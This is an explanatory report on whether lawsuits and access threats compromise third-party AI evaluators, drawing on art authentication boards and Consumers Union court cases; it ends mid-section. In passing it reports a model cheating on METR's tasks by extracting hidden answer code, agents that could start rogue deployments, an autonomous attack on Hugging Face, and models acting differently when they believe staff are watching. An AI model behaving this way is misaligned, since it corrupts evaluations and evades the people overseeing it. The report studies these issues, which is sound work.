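# Liability pressure and the independence of third-party AI evaluators

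## What third-party AI evaluators do and who can be hurt by a wrong verdict

A third-party AI evaluator is a person or organization outside an AI company that tests the company's systems or examines its safety practices and reports the findings. Evaluators typically ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Developers run such tests themselves, but they have reasons to be lenient with their own products, so buyers, insurers and governments want an outside opinion. An unfavorable opinion can cost the developer a lot of money, and the developer may be able to sue the evaluator, stop hiring it, or refuse it access to the next model. An evaluator that fears any of this has a reason to write a less critical report.

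The problem is pressing in December 2026 because outside audits are moving from voluntary practice into law. Illinois enacted the first US state mandate in July, the news service MLex (2026) reported. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California added standards and a state registry for auditors in September, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

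### From public testing to audits

In the simplest evaluation, an evaluator opens an ordinary customer account, gives the model a set of tasks, scores the answers and publishes the result. Most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes stricter examination of "frontier" developers, meaning those whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best. Even a skilled evaluator with only public access cannot test a system that a company uses only internally, and that system may be its most dangerous. Nor can the evaluator see how the company ran its own tests or whether it held back bad results.

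Testing before release requires a contract. The developer hands over the model early, sometimes with a second version stripped of its safeguards, and the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, worked this way on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR ran its own software tasks, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the write-up before publication. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. METR could freely publish anything based only on public facts, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public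 information. METR therefore gave up some control over the report in exchange for deeper access.

Evaluators under contract sometimes review a developer's methods instead of running tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an example. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained copies of it to behave as dangerously as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to critique its design and results.

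An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. Some of the work is verification, which means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power training used. The rest is evaluation in the narrow sense, which means measuring and analyzing how the systems and the organization behave.

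The argument for having evaluators work inside AI companies is that some dangers appear long before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator and hopes to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

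METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of what such an examination can produce. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR needed this access, rather than just a customer account, to judge whether the AI agents at work there could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them hard to shut down.

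But inside access varies a great deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December 2026. The nonprofit's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and read selected internal evaluations, transcripts of earlier test runs and safety case documents, which argue that a system is safe enough to use. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access, and OpenAI will decide on any request for more. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make such differences visible. These range from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody yet knows how to do.

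### Who the evaluators are

Nonprofits do much of the best-known evaluation work. METR, for example, is funded by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It also declines donations from employees of frontier developers.

For-profit firms are entering the field with far more money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. A firm of Accenture's size could afford a lawsuit that might force a charity to close.

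Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Academics do audits too. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo's main complaint is about access to people, because he thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to question gets no further than one with nothing.

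### False passes and false fails

An evaluator gives a false pass when it approves something it should have rejected, and a false fail when it rejects something it should have approved. AI evaluators rarely label a model "pass" or "fail", but their conclusions often amount to one or the other. For example, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. If the model had reached that level, the judgment would be a false pass.

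| Verdict | Who is harmed | Who might sue the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| False fail | The developer, through lost sales or a delayed release; its investors; customers who go without a useful system | The developer |
| False pass | Users; bystanders whom the system injures; businesses, insurers and investors that trusted the report | Any of these, if they can tie their loss to the report |
| Correct fail | Nobody wrongly, though the developer loses as much money as after a false fail | The developer |

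The bottom row matters most for an evaluator's willingness to report bad results. A developer can sue over any adverse verdict, meaning a finding that its system fails, is unsafe or is not what the company says it is, even if the verdict is correct. The developer may believe that the evaluator got it wrong, or may want the next evaluator to be more careful. An evaluator that was right has a better chance of winning the lawsuit, but it still has to pay for lawyers first.

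People hurt by a false pass are in a weaker position. They are scattered, the harm may come months or years later, and they may never learn that an evaluator approved the system. That could change as audits spread. Brundage and colleagues want businesses and government agencies to use audits as a common reference point when deciding whether to adopt a system, and to cite them later as evidence that they took reasonable care. The more people rely on an audit this way, the more will have a grievance if it is wrong.

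### Independence, candor and accuracy

People discussing trustworthy evaluators tend to conflate three properties: having no stake in the result, reporting what one found, and being right. An evaluator can have some of these properties without having the others.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators be independent of frontier companies. The companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Financial ties are easier to check than personal ones. The field is small, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack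 is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that he joined after the investigation had ended.

Financial independence does not guarantee candor. METR takes no money from the companies it examines, but it wrote of its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work depends on strong working relationships with them, and that this affected its judgment calls, including how readily it objected to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a claim one cannot defend is good practice, but readers can't tell which omissions were made for rigor and which to avoid offending the companies. Conversely, a paid assessor can still write a harsh report,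 and OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever they find.

A developer's legal power over a report also tells readers less about the report's candor than they might expect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review, but it redacted nothing and they changed no conclusions. A few weeks later, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely and added that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was candid, even about the redactions, but readers lost the means to check whether it was right.

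Accuracy is in a worse state than the other two. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR openly told readers that it considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

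Better record-keeping would not fix this. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Krywko also describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce found that models answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator cannot assume that a model behaves the same way for everyone.

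Protecting evaluators from lawsuits can help them report candidly, but it doesn't fix bad tests and may shelter careless evaluators. Weak methods also make candor riskier, because a developer unhappy with a verdict will usually find a real flaw to dispute.

### The comparison with art

Art experts have worked under a similar threat for decades. An expert who declines to accept a painting as genuine can destroy most of its value, and the owner of a painting worth millions has the motive and the money to sue. Several boards that gave such opinions, including the Warhol board, closed between the 1990s and 2012 after owners of rejected works had sued some of them. The comparison may have an important limit, because an AI developer is a repeat customer and decides who gets access to its next model, while an artwork's owner is usually one person with one object and little leverage over a board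 except a lawsuit.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new audit laws, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Withholding access is cheaper and quieter than going to court, so a developer may never need to sue, and a shortage of lawsuits would be poor evidence that evaluators speak freely. But a company that must find an auditor every year also has a reason not to sue, because it will have more trouble finding one after taking the last one to court.

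## How lawsuits ended the art authentication boards

Owners have sued art experts over unwelcome opinions for about a century. In the 1920s, a reporter asked the dealer Joseph Duveen about a painting owned by someone named Hahn. Duveen said the original was in the Louvre, and Hahn sued him for defaming the picture. Nobody had hired Duveen to examine it, so he had no chance to ask the owner to promise not to sue, according to the law firm Herrick's *The True Cost of Authentication Litigation* (2013).

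The authentication boards that artists' estates set up decades later did have that chance. Owners asked them whether a painting was genuine, and a board could refuse to look at it until the owner signed a contract. The board that judged works attributed to Andy Warhol closed even though it had such a contract, liability insurance and a wealthy parent foundation.

### The Warhol board and its contract

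Warhol died in 1987 and left most of his estate, including nearly 100,000 works, to a new charity, the Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts. The foundation gives grants to arts organizations and for years raised money by selling Warhols. In 1995 it set up the Andy Warhol Art Authentication Board, a separate nonprofit, to judge works that other people owned. The first two members were big Warhol dealers, according to the *Amended Class Action Complaint* that a disappointed owner later filed, and the foundation replaced them after an uproar.

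The board charged nothing. It ruled that a work was by Warhol, that it was not, or that the board had no opinion for now. It stamped rejected works "DENIED", met in secret and generally gave no reasons. One of its lawyers, Ronald Spencer, said in 2003 that reasons would give forgers a roadmap. The foundation's president estimated that the board reviewed about 6,600 works. According to the blog post *Warhol Art Authentication Board to be dissolved in early 2012* (2011), the board cost $500,000 a year to run. Over 16 years, that is roughly $1,200 a work.

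Every owner first had to sign a "submission agreement", which seems to have protected the board about as fully as a contract could. Its text appears in *Simon-Whelan v. The Andy Warhol Foundation For The Visual Arts, Inc* (2009), a ruling by the federal court for the Southern District of New York on the suit that followed. The owner promised not to sue the board, the foundation, the estate or anyone working for them over the verdict, even on the ground that it was wrong (a covenant not to sue). The owner also agreed to indemnify them, meaning to cover their legal costs and liabilities if the owner or a later buyer brought a claim anyway.

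### "Double Denied"

Joe Simon-Whelan, a film producer living in London, bought a red Warhol self-portrait for $195,000 in 1989. *Case against Warhol Foundation withdrawn* (Lindsay Pollock, 2010) reported from the court papers that Warhol's executor, Fred Hughes, and the foundation's sales agent, Vincent Fremont, had both accepted the picture as genuine, and that it had passed through Christie's and several dealers. In 2001 Simon-Whelan arranged to sell it for $2 million and submitted it to the Warhol authentication board to complete the sale. The board rejected it in February 2002. He spent more than a year documenting its origins and resubmitted it, but the board rejected it again in 2003, so he called it "Double Denied".

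Simon-Whelan and the board disagreed partly about what had happened in 1965 and partly about how much an artist has to do for a picture to be his, rather than about forgery in the ordinary sense. In the mid-1960s, the collector Richard Ekstract had given Warhol $16,000 worth of video equipment and received an acetate, a transparent sheet carrying the image, from which a commercial printer made a series of self-portraits. Simon-Whelan argued that Warhol had authorized this and that outsourcing the work was typical of him. The board replied that the printer took his instructions from somebody else and never had contact with Warhol. Commentary on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' articles, attributed the controversy around the board more to Warhol's factory-like methods and his fame than to anything the board did.

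The board's rejections influenced even people who disagreed with them. The London dealer Anthony d'Offay owned a signed and dated picture from the same series, which had appeared, with Warhol's knowledge, in a 1970 catalogue of his work. The board rejected that one too. D'Offay and the museums taking over his collection then left the painting out of the transfer, although the Tate said it had no reason of its own to doubt it (Burns, 2011, *The problem with authenticating Warhol*).

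Simon-Whelan sued in July 2007. The covenant barred any claim that the board was simply mistaken, so he accused the foundation, the board and Fremont of a 20-year conspiracy to control the market for Warhols. The foundation owned a huge stock of them, and he claimed it used the board to declare other people's pictures fake, making its own scarcer and more expensive. That would violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and its New York equivalent. He also alleged fraud, saying Fremont had urged him to submit the painting while knowing the board would reject it. He sued on behalf of a whole class of Warhol buyers, so the potential liability extended well beyond one painting.

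In May 2009 Judge Laura Taylor Swain let most of the suit go ahead. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible claim, so she did not decide who was right. Under New York law, no one can use a contract to escape liability for their own intentional wrongdoing. Simon-Whelan had alleged such wrongdoing, so the covenant could not end the case. Swain allowed his fraud claim, his claim that the second rejection had shut him out of the market as a seller, and his claim that the board had misdescribed the painting in its letters. She dismissed his claim that the conspiracy had made him overpay in 1989, because he had not bought from the foundation and had waited far too long to sue.

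The ruling exposed the contract's weak point, which was that it would protect an honest board only after a court had determined that the board was honest. Most of the expense came from settling that question, as the two sides went on to exchange documents, question witnesses under oath and hire experts.

Simon-Whelan withdrew his lawsuit in November 2010, before it went to trial, saying he could not afford to continue. He told the press, "I can't fight this organisation, it's too big." The settlement required him to admit that there was no evidence of conspiracy, fraud or other illegal conduct. Susan Shaer, who owned another picture from the series and had brought a nearly identical suit in January 2010, also dropped her case, and neither plaintiff received any money.

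Both sides said money had decided the outcome. The foundation's president, Joel Wachs, called the suit "a blatant attempt to shake down the foundation". An account republished in Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Kills Antitrust Lawsuit Over Authentication* described a charity with $309 million in assets hiring David Boies, one of the most prominent antitrust lawyers in the country, against a solo practitioner and a small firm. An admission from a plaintiff who has run out of money is weaker evidence than a trial verdict. Still, this plaintiff had more than a year after Swain's ruling to find proof of a conspiracy, and he produced none that he was willing to take to a jury.

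### Who paid the $7 million

The foundation said it had spent nearly $7 million on the defense. That would have paid for about 14 years of the board's ordinary work.

The Andy Warhol Foundation had bought insurance against such lawsuits. According to *Andy Warhol Found. for the Visual Arts, Inc. v Philadelphia Indem. Ins* (Judge O. Peter Sherwood, 2012), the insurer first refused to pay anything, then offered $225,000 in August 2008, and later agreed to pay the rest of a $2 million professional liability policy. The foundation sought another $4.6 million under its directors and officers policies, each of which had a $10 million limit. The insurer argued that these policies excluded "professional services" and that authenticating art was one. Sherwood rejected this argument in December 2012 because an insurer must state its exclusions clearly. One of the policies listed the professions it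 excluded, including veterinarians and chiropodists, but did not mention art authenticators.

The two sides settled in June 2013 for about $6.6 million, according to Center for Art Law's *Warhol Foundation Wins $6.6 Million Insurance Payment After Six Years* (2013). That figure equals the $2 million already paid plus the $4.6 million in dispute, so it may include the earlier payment. Either way, the insurer had repaid "the lion's share" of the legal costs, according to the foundation's press release, which Berkshire Fine Arts' *Warhol Foundation Settles Suit* (2013) reprinted.

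The indemnity turned out to be worthless. The foundation could have pursued Simon-Whelan and Shaer for its costs under the agreements they had signed, but it hired investigators to look into their assets and found that they did not own enough to justify the effort. An indemnity is useful only if the party that signed it can pay, so an AI evaluator, whose counterparty may be worth a trillion dollars, would be better placed in this respect than the Warhol board.

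The board was gone by the time the insurance money arrived. The foundation announced on October 19, 2011 that it would dissolve the board early in 2012, and it took no new requests after that day. It officially attributed the decision to a strategic review and a wish to spend as much as possible on grants. Wachs was blunter: "Our money should be going to artists, not lawyers." At that point the foundation had recovered $2 million of its $7 million and was in court over the rest.

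### The other artists' boards

No comparable figure for legal costs has emerged from the other bodies, and their histories fit the Warhol pattern only loosely.

| Body | Suit | Outcome | How the body explained itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhol board, dissolved early 2012 | Simon-Whelan (2007) and Shaer (2010), for conspiracy and fraud | Both withdrawn in 2010 for no payment | Wanted more money for grants |
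| Basquiat committee, closing set for September 2012 | Owner of *Fuego Flores*, for up to $5 million | Dismissed; the painting ended up accepted | Had fulfilled its goal |
| Haring committee, dissolved September 2012 | Bilinski and others (2014), for antitrust violations and defamation | Dismissed in 2015 and again on appeal | Wanted resources for its charitable work |
| Calder Foundation | Thome (2007), for refusing to list his stage sets | Dismissed, and again on appeal in 2009 | Gave Thome no explanation |

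Jean-Michel Basquiat's estate ran an authentication committee for 18 years, and it reviewed more than 2,000 works. In January 2012 the committee announced that it would disband that September because it had fulfilled its goal of giving the public a chance to get an opinion. That reason is plausible, since Basquiat died at 27 and a committee could have worked through most of what he left, but there had also been a lawsuit. Center for Art Law's *Authentication Committees Disband* recounts that the owner of *Fuego Flores*, a 1983 painting that had sold at Sotheby's in 2009 for more than $1.3 million, sued because the committee declined to call it genuine. The suit ended in dismissal, and the committee authenticated the painting. The published account leaves unclear whether new evidence persuaded the committee or authenticating the painting was the least expensive way out of the suit.

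The Keith Haring Foundation's trustees voted unanimously to dissolve its authentication committee and announced the decision on September 14, 2012. They said the money would do more good in the charitable work Haring had intended. In *The Keith Haring Foundation Announces Its Decision To Disband Authentication Committee*, Tarsis attributed the decision to an increasingly litigious art market. She gave the same explanation for the Roy Lichtenstein Foundation and the Noguchi Museum, which had also stopped authenticating art.

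The dispute behind the well-known suit against the Haring Foundation began before the foundation's authentication committee closed, but the suit itself came in 2014, too late to have caused the closure. Elizabeth Bilinski submitted photographs of 41 works in 2007, and the committee rejected them within weeks without giving a reason. When she tried to resubmit in 2010, the foundation told her to go through lawyers because she had already threatened to sue, according to her account in Judge Denise Cote's ruling in *Bilinski et al v. The Keith Haring Foundation, Inc*. Such a threat leaves no court record unless somebody later sues, so counting lawsuits will undercount the pressure on a board.

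The foundation still ended up in court after closing the committee. In 2013 it sued the organizers of a Miami exhibition that included works belonging to Bilinski and other collectors. The organizers agreed to take most of the works down, and the foundation issued a press release calling them fake. The collectors, who together owned 111 supposed Harings, then sued the foundation over the press release and the earlier rejections.

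Cote dismissed all the claims in March 2015. The press release did not defame the collectors, because it disparaged their pictures and not them, and they had not identified a particular lost sale and its price. On antitrust, she wrote that a foundation that no longer authenticated anything could not plausibly control the authentication of Harings, which was one of the differences from the Warhol case. Quitting authentication had therefore made the foundation harder to sue on antitrust grounds. The appeals court upheld the dismissal that December, according to the law firm Grossman LLP's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Collectors’ Claims Against Keith Haring Foundation* (2015).

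The Calder Foundation did even better by saying nothing. In 1975 the musician Joel Thome arranged to re-create a stage set that Alexander Calder had designed in the 1930s. Calder reviewed the plans and wrote on them that construction could begin, but he died before seeing the finished sets. In 1997 Thome needed money and asked the foundation to list them in its catalogue raisonné, the scholarly inventory of everything an artist made. Buyers treat a missing entry as a sign that a work is not genuine. The foundation acknowledged his documents, and its director, by Thome's account, even agreed on the wording of the entry. But the foundation never listed the sets or explained why.

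The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division's *Thome v. Alexander & Louisa* (2009) expressed sympathy for Thome and some puzzlement at the foundation's silence, and ruled against him. A private foundation has no duty to give an opinion, and a court will not order it to list a work, even one that the court itself believes to be authentic. Put next to the Warhol ruling from the same year, the incentive is perverse. A board that studied a picture twice and said no spent $7 million defending itself, while a foundation that left an owner waiting for a decade got the case thrown out at the start. (The comparison is a bit unfair, since Thome did not allege a conspiracy to corner the market.)

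Simon-Whelan's antitrust theory had been used before. Swain relied on two earlier cases over Jackson Pollocks, *Vitale v. Marlborough Gallery* (1994) and *Kramer v. Pollock-Krasner Foundation* (1995). In *Vitale*, a judge had accepted, for an early ruling, that one artist's paintings might count as a market that somebody could illegally monopolize. It is unclear whether these suits led the Pollock-Krasner board to close, because accounts of when it closed differ by about a decade. Some put the closure in the mid-1990s, just after the suits. Herrick lists it among the closures since 2006, which would make a connection with the suits much harder to argue.

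### The charge that the judges owned the goods

Critics of the boards argued that a foundation that owns and sells an artist's work should not judge whether other people's examples are authentic, because it gains when those examples drop out of the market.

The most damaging evidence concerns 44 paintings that belonged to Rupert Jasen Smith, Warhol's main outside printer. In 1991 the Warhol estate asked Smith's heirs to hand them over, saying they were not by Warhol and might harm his reputation. The board reviewed them in June 2003 and agreed that they were not by Warhol, noting bad signatures and "inherently dishonest" circumstances. In October 2003 it reversed itself on some of them, and the minutes of that meeting are missing. Fremont, who sat in on the board's meetings as a consultant, had suggested the new review. He later sold some of the approved paintings for the foundation, reportedly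 on a commission of 6% to 10%. *Lawsuit raises questions about Warhol authentication process* (Burns, 2013) reported all this from an exposé by the critic Richard Dorment in the *New York Review of Books*. Wachs called it a "rehash of the same lies, distortions and half-truths" and correctly said nobody had ever proven any of it in court.

It looks bad, but it doesn't establish that the board was corrupt. Experts do change their minds, and the board's submission agreement had always reserved its right to do so. The allegation is that the board was strict with outsiders and lenient with the foundation's own stock. Testing that would require comparing how often the board approved similar works from each group. A few suspicious reversals picked out by a plaintiff's lawyers and a hostile critic can't settle it.

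Another embarrassment had no obvious connection to money. Pontus Hultén, a celebrated museum director, had claimed that more than 100 wooden Brillo boxes were made with Warhol's permission for a Stockholm show in 1968. The Swedish newspaper *Expressen* investigated for three years, and in 2010 the board concluded that only 10 to 15 boxes dated from 1968. Another 105 dated from 1990, three years after Warhol's death. Boards are sued for the works they reject, and nobody had a strong reason to sue over these boxes while the market accepted them, so it took journalists to expose the ones that should have been rejected.

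The conflict of interest also gave the lawyers grounds to sue. Simon-Whelan got past the covenant by alleging that the foundation rejected other owners' Warhols to raise the price of its own, a claim that would not have been plausible against a panel of professors with no art to sell. But owning art was not enough by itself. Cote found no plausible conspiracy in the Haring case, even though the Haring Foundation held a collection worth about $25 million, had sold $4.6 million of Harings between 2008 and 2011, and had some directors who had inherited works from the artist. She noted that the collectors valued their own Harings at $40 million, so auction houses had little reason to boycott those works in order to sell the foundation's smaller collection.

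AI evaluators do not sell rival models, so this theory would fit them badly. It would fit better if an evaluator had a stake in a competing AI company.

### Whether lawsuits killed the boards

The simplest explanation for the boards' closure is that lawsuits from disappointed owners forced them to shut down, and much of the evidence supports this for the Warhol board. Wachs, the foundation's president, named lawyers as the reason. The legal bill was very large relative to the board's budget, and the service earned no fees that could have covered another. Wachs also told Burns that closing the board would spare the foundation from bearing the work, the risk and the lawsuits alone.

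The Warhol foundation could afford to keep its authentication board running, since it had $309 million in assets, had won the Simon-Whelan lawsuit, and was recovering its costs. But it had little reason to. The board was a free service to Warhol owners and the art trade, and it brought the foundation accusations of fraud. In September 2012 the foundation also decided to sell its whole remaining collection of about 20,000 works through Christie's. This suggests that it was leaving the Warhol business altogether, and it might have closed the board at around the same time even without the lawsuit. The lawsuit seems to have made an optional service unpleasant and expensive, so the foundation dropped it.

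The evidence that lawsuits ended the Basquiat and Haring committees is weaker. Both gave other reasons for closing, and neither had faced litigation like the Warhol board's. But they announced their closures within a year of the Warhol announcement, and their trustees may have been frightened by a suit against another board. An institution that closed out of fear of being sued would naturally say that its work was done or that its charity came first, so the official explanations are weak evidence either way.

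The defendants' winning record is weaker evidence than it appears against the view that lawsuits ended the boards. Experts who talk to the lawyers at Herrick mainly fear the cost of getting a court to enforce the agreement and dismiss the case, rather than losing. The Calder, Haring and Warhol foundations all won, but only Calder and Haring got their cases dismissed before the costly exchange of evidence began.

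The Warhol suit also did some good. The board met in secret and rarely explained its decisions, and outsiders know about the Smith paintings because the litigation made some of its minutes public. Grossman LLP, writing while New York legislators considered a bill to protect authenticators, argued that even an unsuccessful suit can check experts who have great power over prices and don't disclose how they use it. But the litigation was extremely expensive, and the board could have reduced critics' suspicion by publishing its reasons.

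### What came after

Several foundations moved their judgments of authenticity into catalogues raisonnés. The Warhol Foundation had finished three volumes by 2011, covering paintings and sculpture up to 1974, and Wachs expected the rest to take about 20 years. He said a catalogue serves scholarship rather than the market. Its editors decide which works to examine and when, without a seller waiting on their answer to complete a $2 million sale.

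Replacing verdicts with a catalogue does little to protect experts from lawsuits, because buyers read a missing entry as a rejection, which can still wipe out a work's value. When the Warhol board closed, Center for Art Law warned that the Warhol catalogue could bring on the same lawsuits. Thome's suit had already been about a catalogue. Center for Art Law's *Case Review* (2019) reports that the Mayor Gallery later sued the compilers of the Agnes Martin catalogue raisonné, and that a court ruled on the case in 2019.

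Auction houses and dealers took on some of the checking. Oliver Barker of Sotheby's said his firm would do its own due diligence on Warhols, as it did for nearly every other artist. Owners can also hire private experts and laboratories, with mixed results. Bilinski commissioned a forensic analysis of two of her Harings, which found that they "could be considered as having been produced in the mid-1980s" but did not establish that Haring painted them. She also alleged that a Sotheby's representative thought her works were authentic but would not help sell them because of the foundation's executive director.

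The evidence on how the closure affected prices is mostly opinion from the weeks after the Warhol announcement. Anders Petterson, who runs the research firm ArtTactic, thought it left the market "adrift", while Barker expected only an inconvenience. Burns's figures support Barker's view. Only 16 of the 49 Warhols on offer in New York that month had ever been before the board, and none of the five most expensive Warhols sold at auction carried its stamp. All five were in the catalogue raisonné, as were the paintings from 1960 to 1965, which made up 65% of the Warhol market in 2010. Owners of later or minor works had the most to lose, because the catalogue would not reach those works for years.

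The Haring collectors claimed in their lawsuit that closing the committee had raised the value of works it had already approved. This is plausible because nobody could get a new certificate, but they gave no prices. Testing the claim would require comparing the price gap between approved and unapproved works by the same artist before and after the board closed. Herrick argued in 2013 that the market had managed without such boards for hundreds of years and would do so again. The firm was more worried that independent experts might stop giving opinions at all.

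### How much a few closures can prove

These boards are famous because they closed. A list of them leaves out the bodies that owners sued but that carried on, and those that shut quietly with no legal trouble, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a lawsuit is to close a board. Estimating that risk would require following every body that was authenticating art in, say, 1995. Even that sample would be small, because most artists never had a board.

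The Warhol case shows that a defendant with a signed covenant, an indemnity, insurance and a wealthy parent organization can defeat a suit and still decide, during the years it waits to get its money back, that the work isn't worth it. An AI evaluator that depends on donations would have fewer of these protections, but it would have a stronger reason to continue because evaluation is its main purpose rather than a sideline to giving grants.

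The closures are weaker evidence about candor, which matters more for AI. A board that stays open and quietly approves doubtful pictures does more harm than one that closes, because it continues to mislead people, and it attracts fewer lawsuits. These cases don't measure how often that happened, and in the best-documented episode the board did not give in to legal pressure. In April 2003 Simon-Whelan's lawyer wrote to the Warhol board demanding a chance to argue for the painting. Four days later the board's lawyer warned the insurer that a claim might be coming, but in May the board rejected the painting again.

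## Product and security testers that were sued over bad reviews

Consumers Union (CU), the American nonprofit behind the magazine *Consumer Reports*, has tested products since 1936 and has publicly called some of them dangerous or useless. Its president, Jim Guest, said that by late 2004 companies had sued it 15 times and it had prevailed every time (Parloff 2004, in *Fortune*). That is roughly one lawsuit every four and a half years. CU still tests products, so lawsuits over bad verdicts don't have to end as they did for the Warhol board. CU's survival is a bit surprising, because the board had a covenant not to sue and CU had no such promise from manufacturers.

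### Bose and the honest mistake

In May 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and complained that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc. (1984)*. The magazine refused to retract the review, and Bose sued for product disparagement, which means publishing a damaging falsehood about someone's goods.

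The trial judge decided that the sound actually wandered "along the wall" between the two speakers. The reviewer testified that he had meant this, but the judge did not believe him. Bose won $115,296 plus interest, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc.* Stereophile noted that Bose was the first company to beat Consumers Union in court.

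Consumers Union won the appeal, and the Supreme Court upheld that result by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). The question was whether Consumers Union had acted with "actual malice", which means publishing a false statement while knowing it is false or with reckless disregard for whether it is true. The Court held that the reviewer had chosen the wrong words and later tried to rationalize them, but that this did not prove he knew they were wrong when he wrote them. The justices also required appeals judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge.

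An evaluator can therefore get a fact wrong, damage a company's sales and still owe nothing, provided it was honest. This protection is valuable to AI evaluators, whose methods are unsettled. But as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out, the Supreme Court did not directly decide whether the actual malice rule applies to product disparagement, because Bose never disputed that it had to prove actual malice. Consumers Union also had to wait until 14 years after its review to win the case.

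### Suzuki and the cost of getting to trial

The Suzuki case was much more dangerous for CU because it involved evidence of possible test-rigging, rather than just a badly chosen phrase. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (2003), CU tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small SUV, in April 1988 on a course that simulated swerving around an obstacle and back into lane. Two test drivers made 37 runs without tipping it, and both rated it at least as highly as the rival vehicles. A former employee testified that the magazine's editorial director then told one of the drivers, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will."

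CU's technical director, who was not a test driver, drove next. On his tenth run two wheels left the ground, and an onlooker yelled "yeah!" CU then redesigned the course to reproduce the swerve that had tipped the car, giving drivers less distance for the first lane change and moving the obstacle three feet. On the new course the Samurai tipped repeatedly at around 40 miles per hour, and none of the other vehicles did. CU rated the Samurai "Not Acceptable".

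Suzuki called this rigging. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had also criticized the test in 1988 because the results depended on the driver and nobody could reliably reproduce them. The agency found that the Samurai's record in rollover crashes was within the range of most similar vehicles. CU replied that NHTSA had run no tests of its own, and that the agency's accident data showed the Samurai rolling over in single-vehicle crashes more than twice as often as the average SUV. In 2000 Congress ordered NHTSA to develop a rollover test that involved actual driving, and CU's double lane change was one of the maneuvers the agency considered.

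Suzuki did not sue until 1996, after CU's 60th anniversary issue said that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". Suzuki sought $60 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. The district judge ruled for CU without a trial, concluding that no reasonable jury could find actual malice on this evidence. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision and allowed the case to go to a jury.

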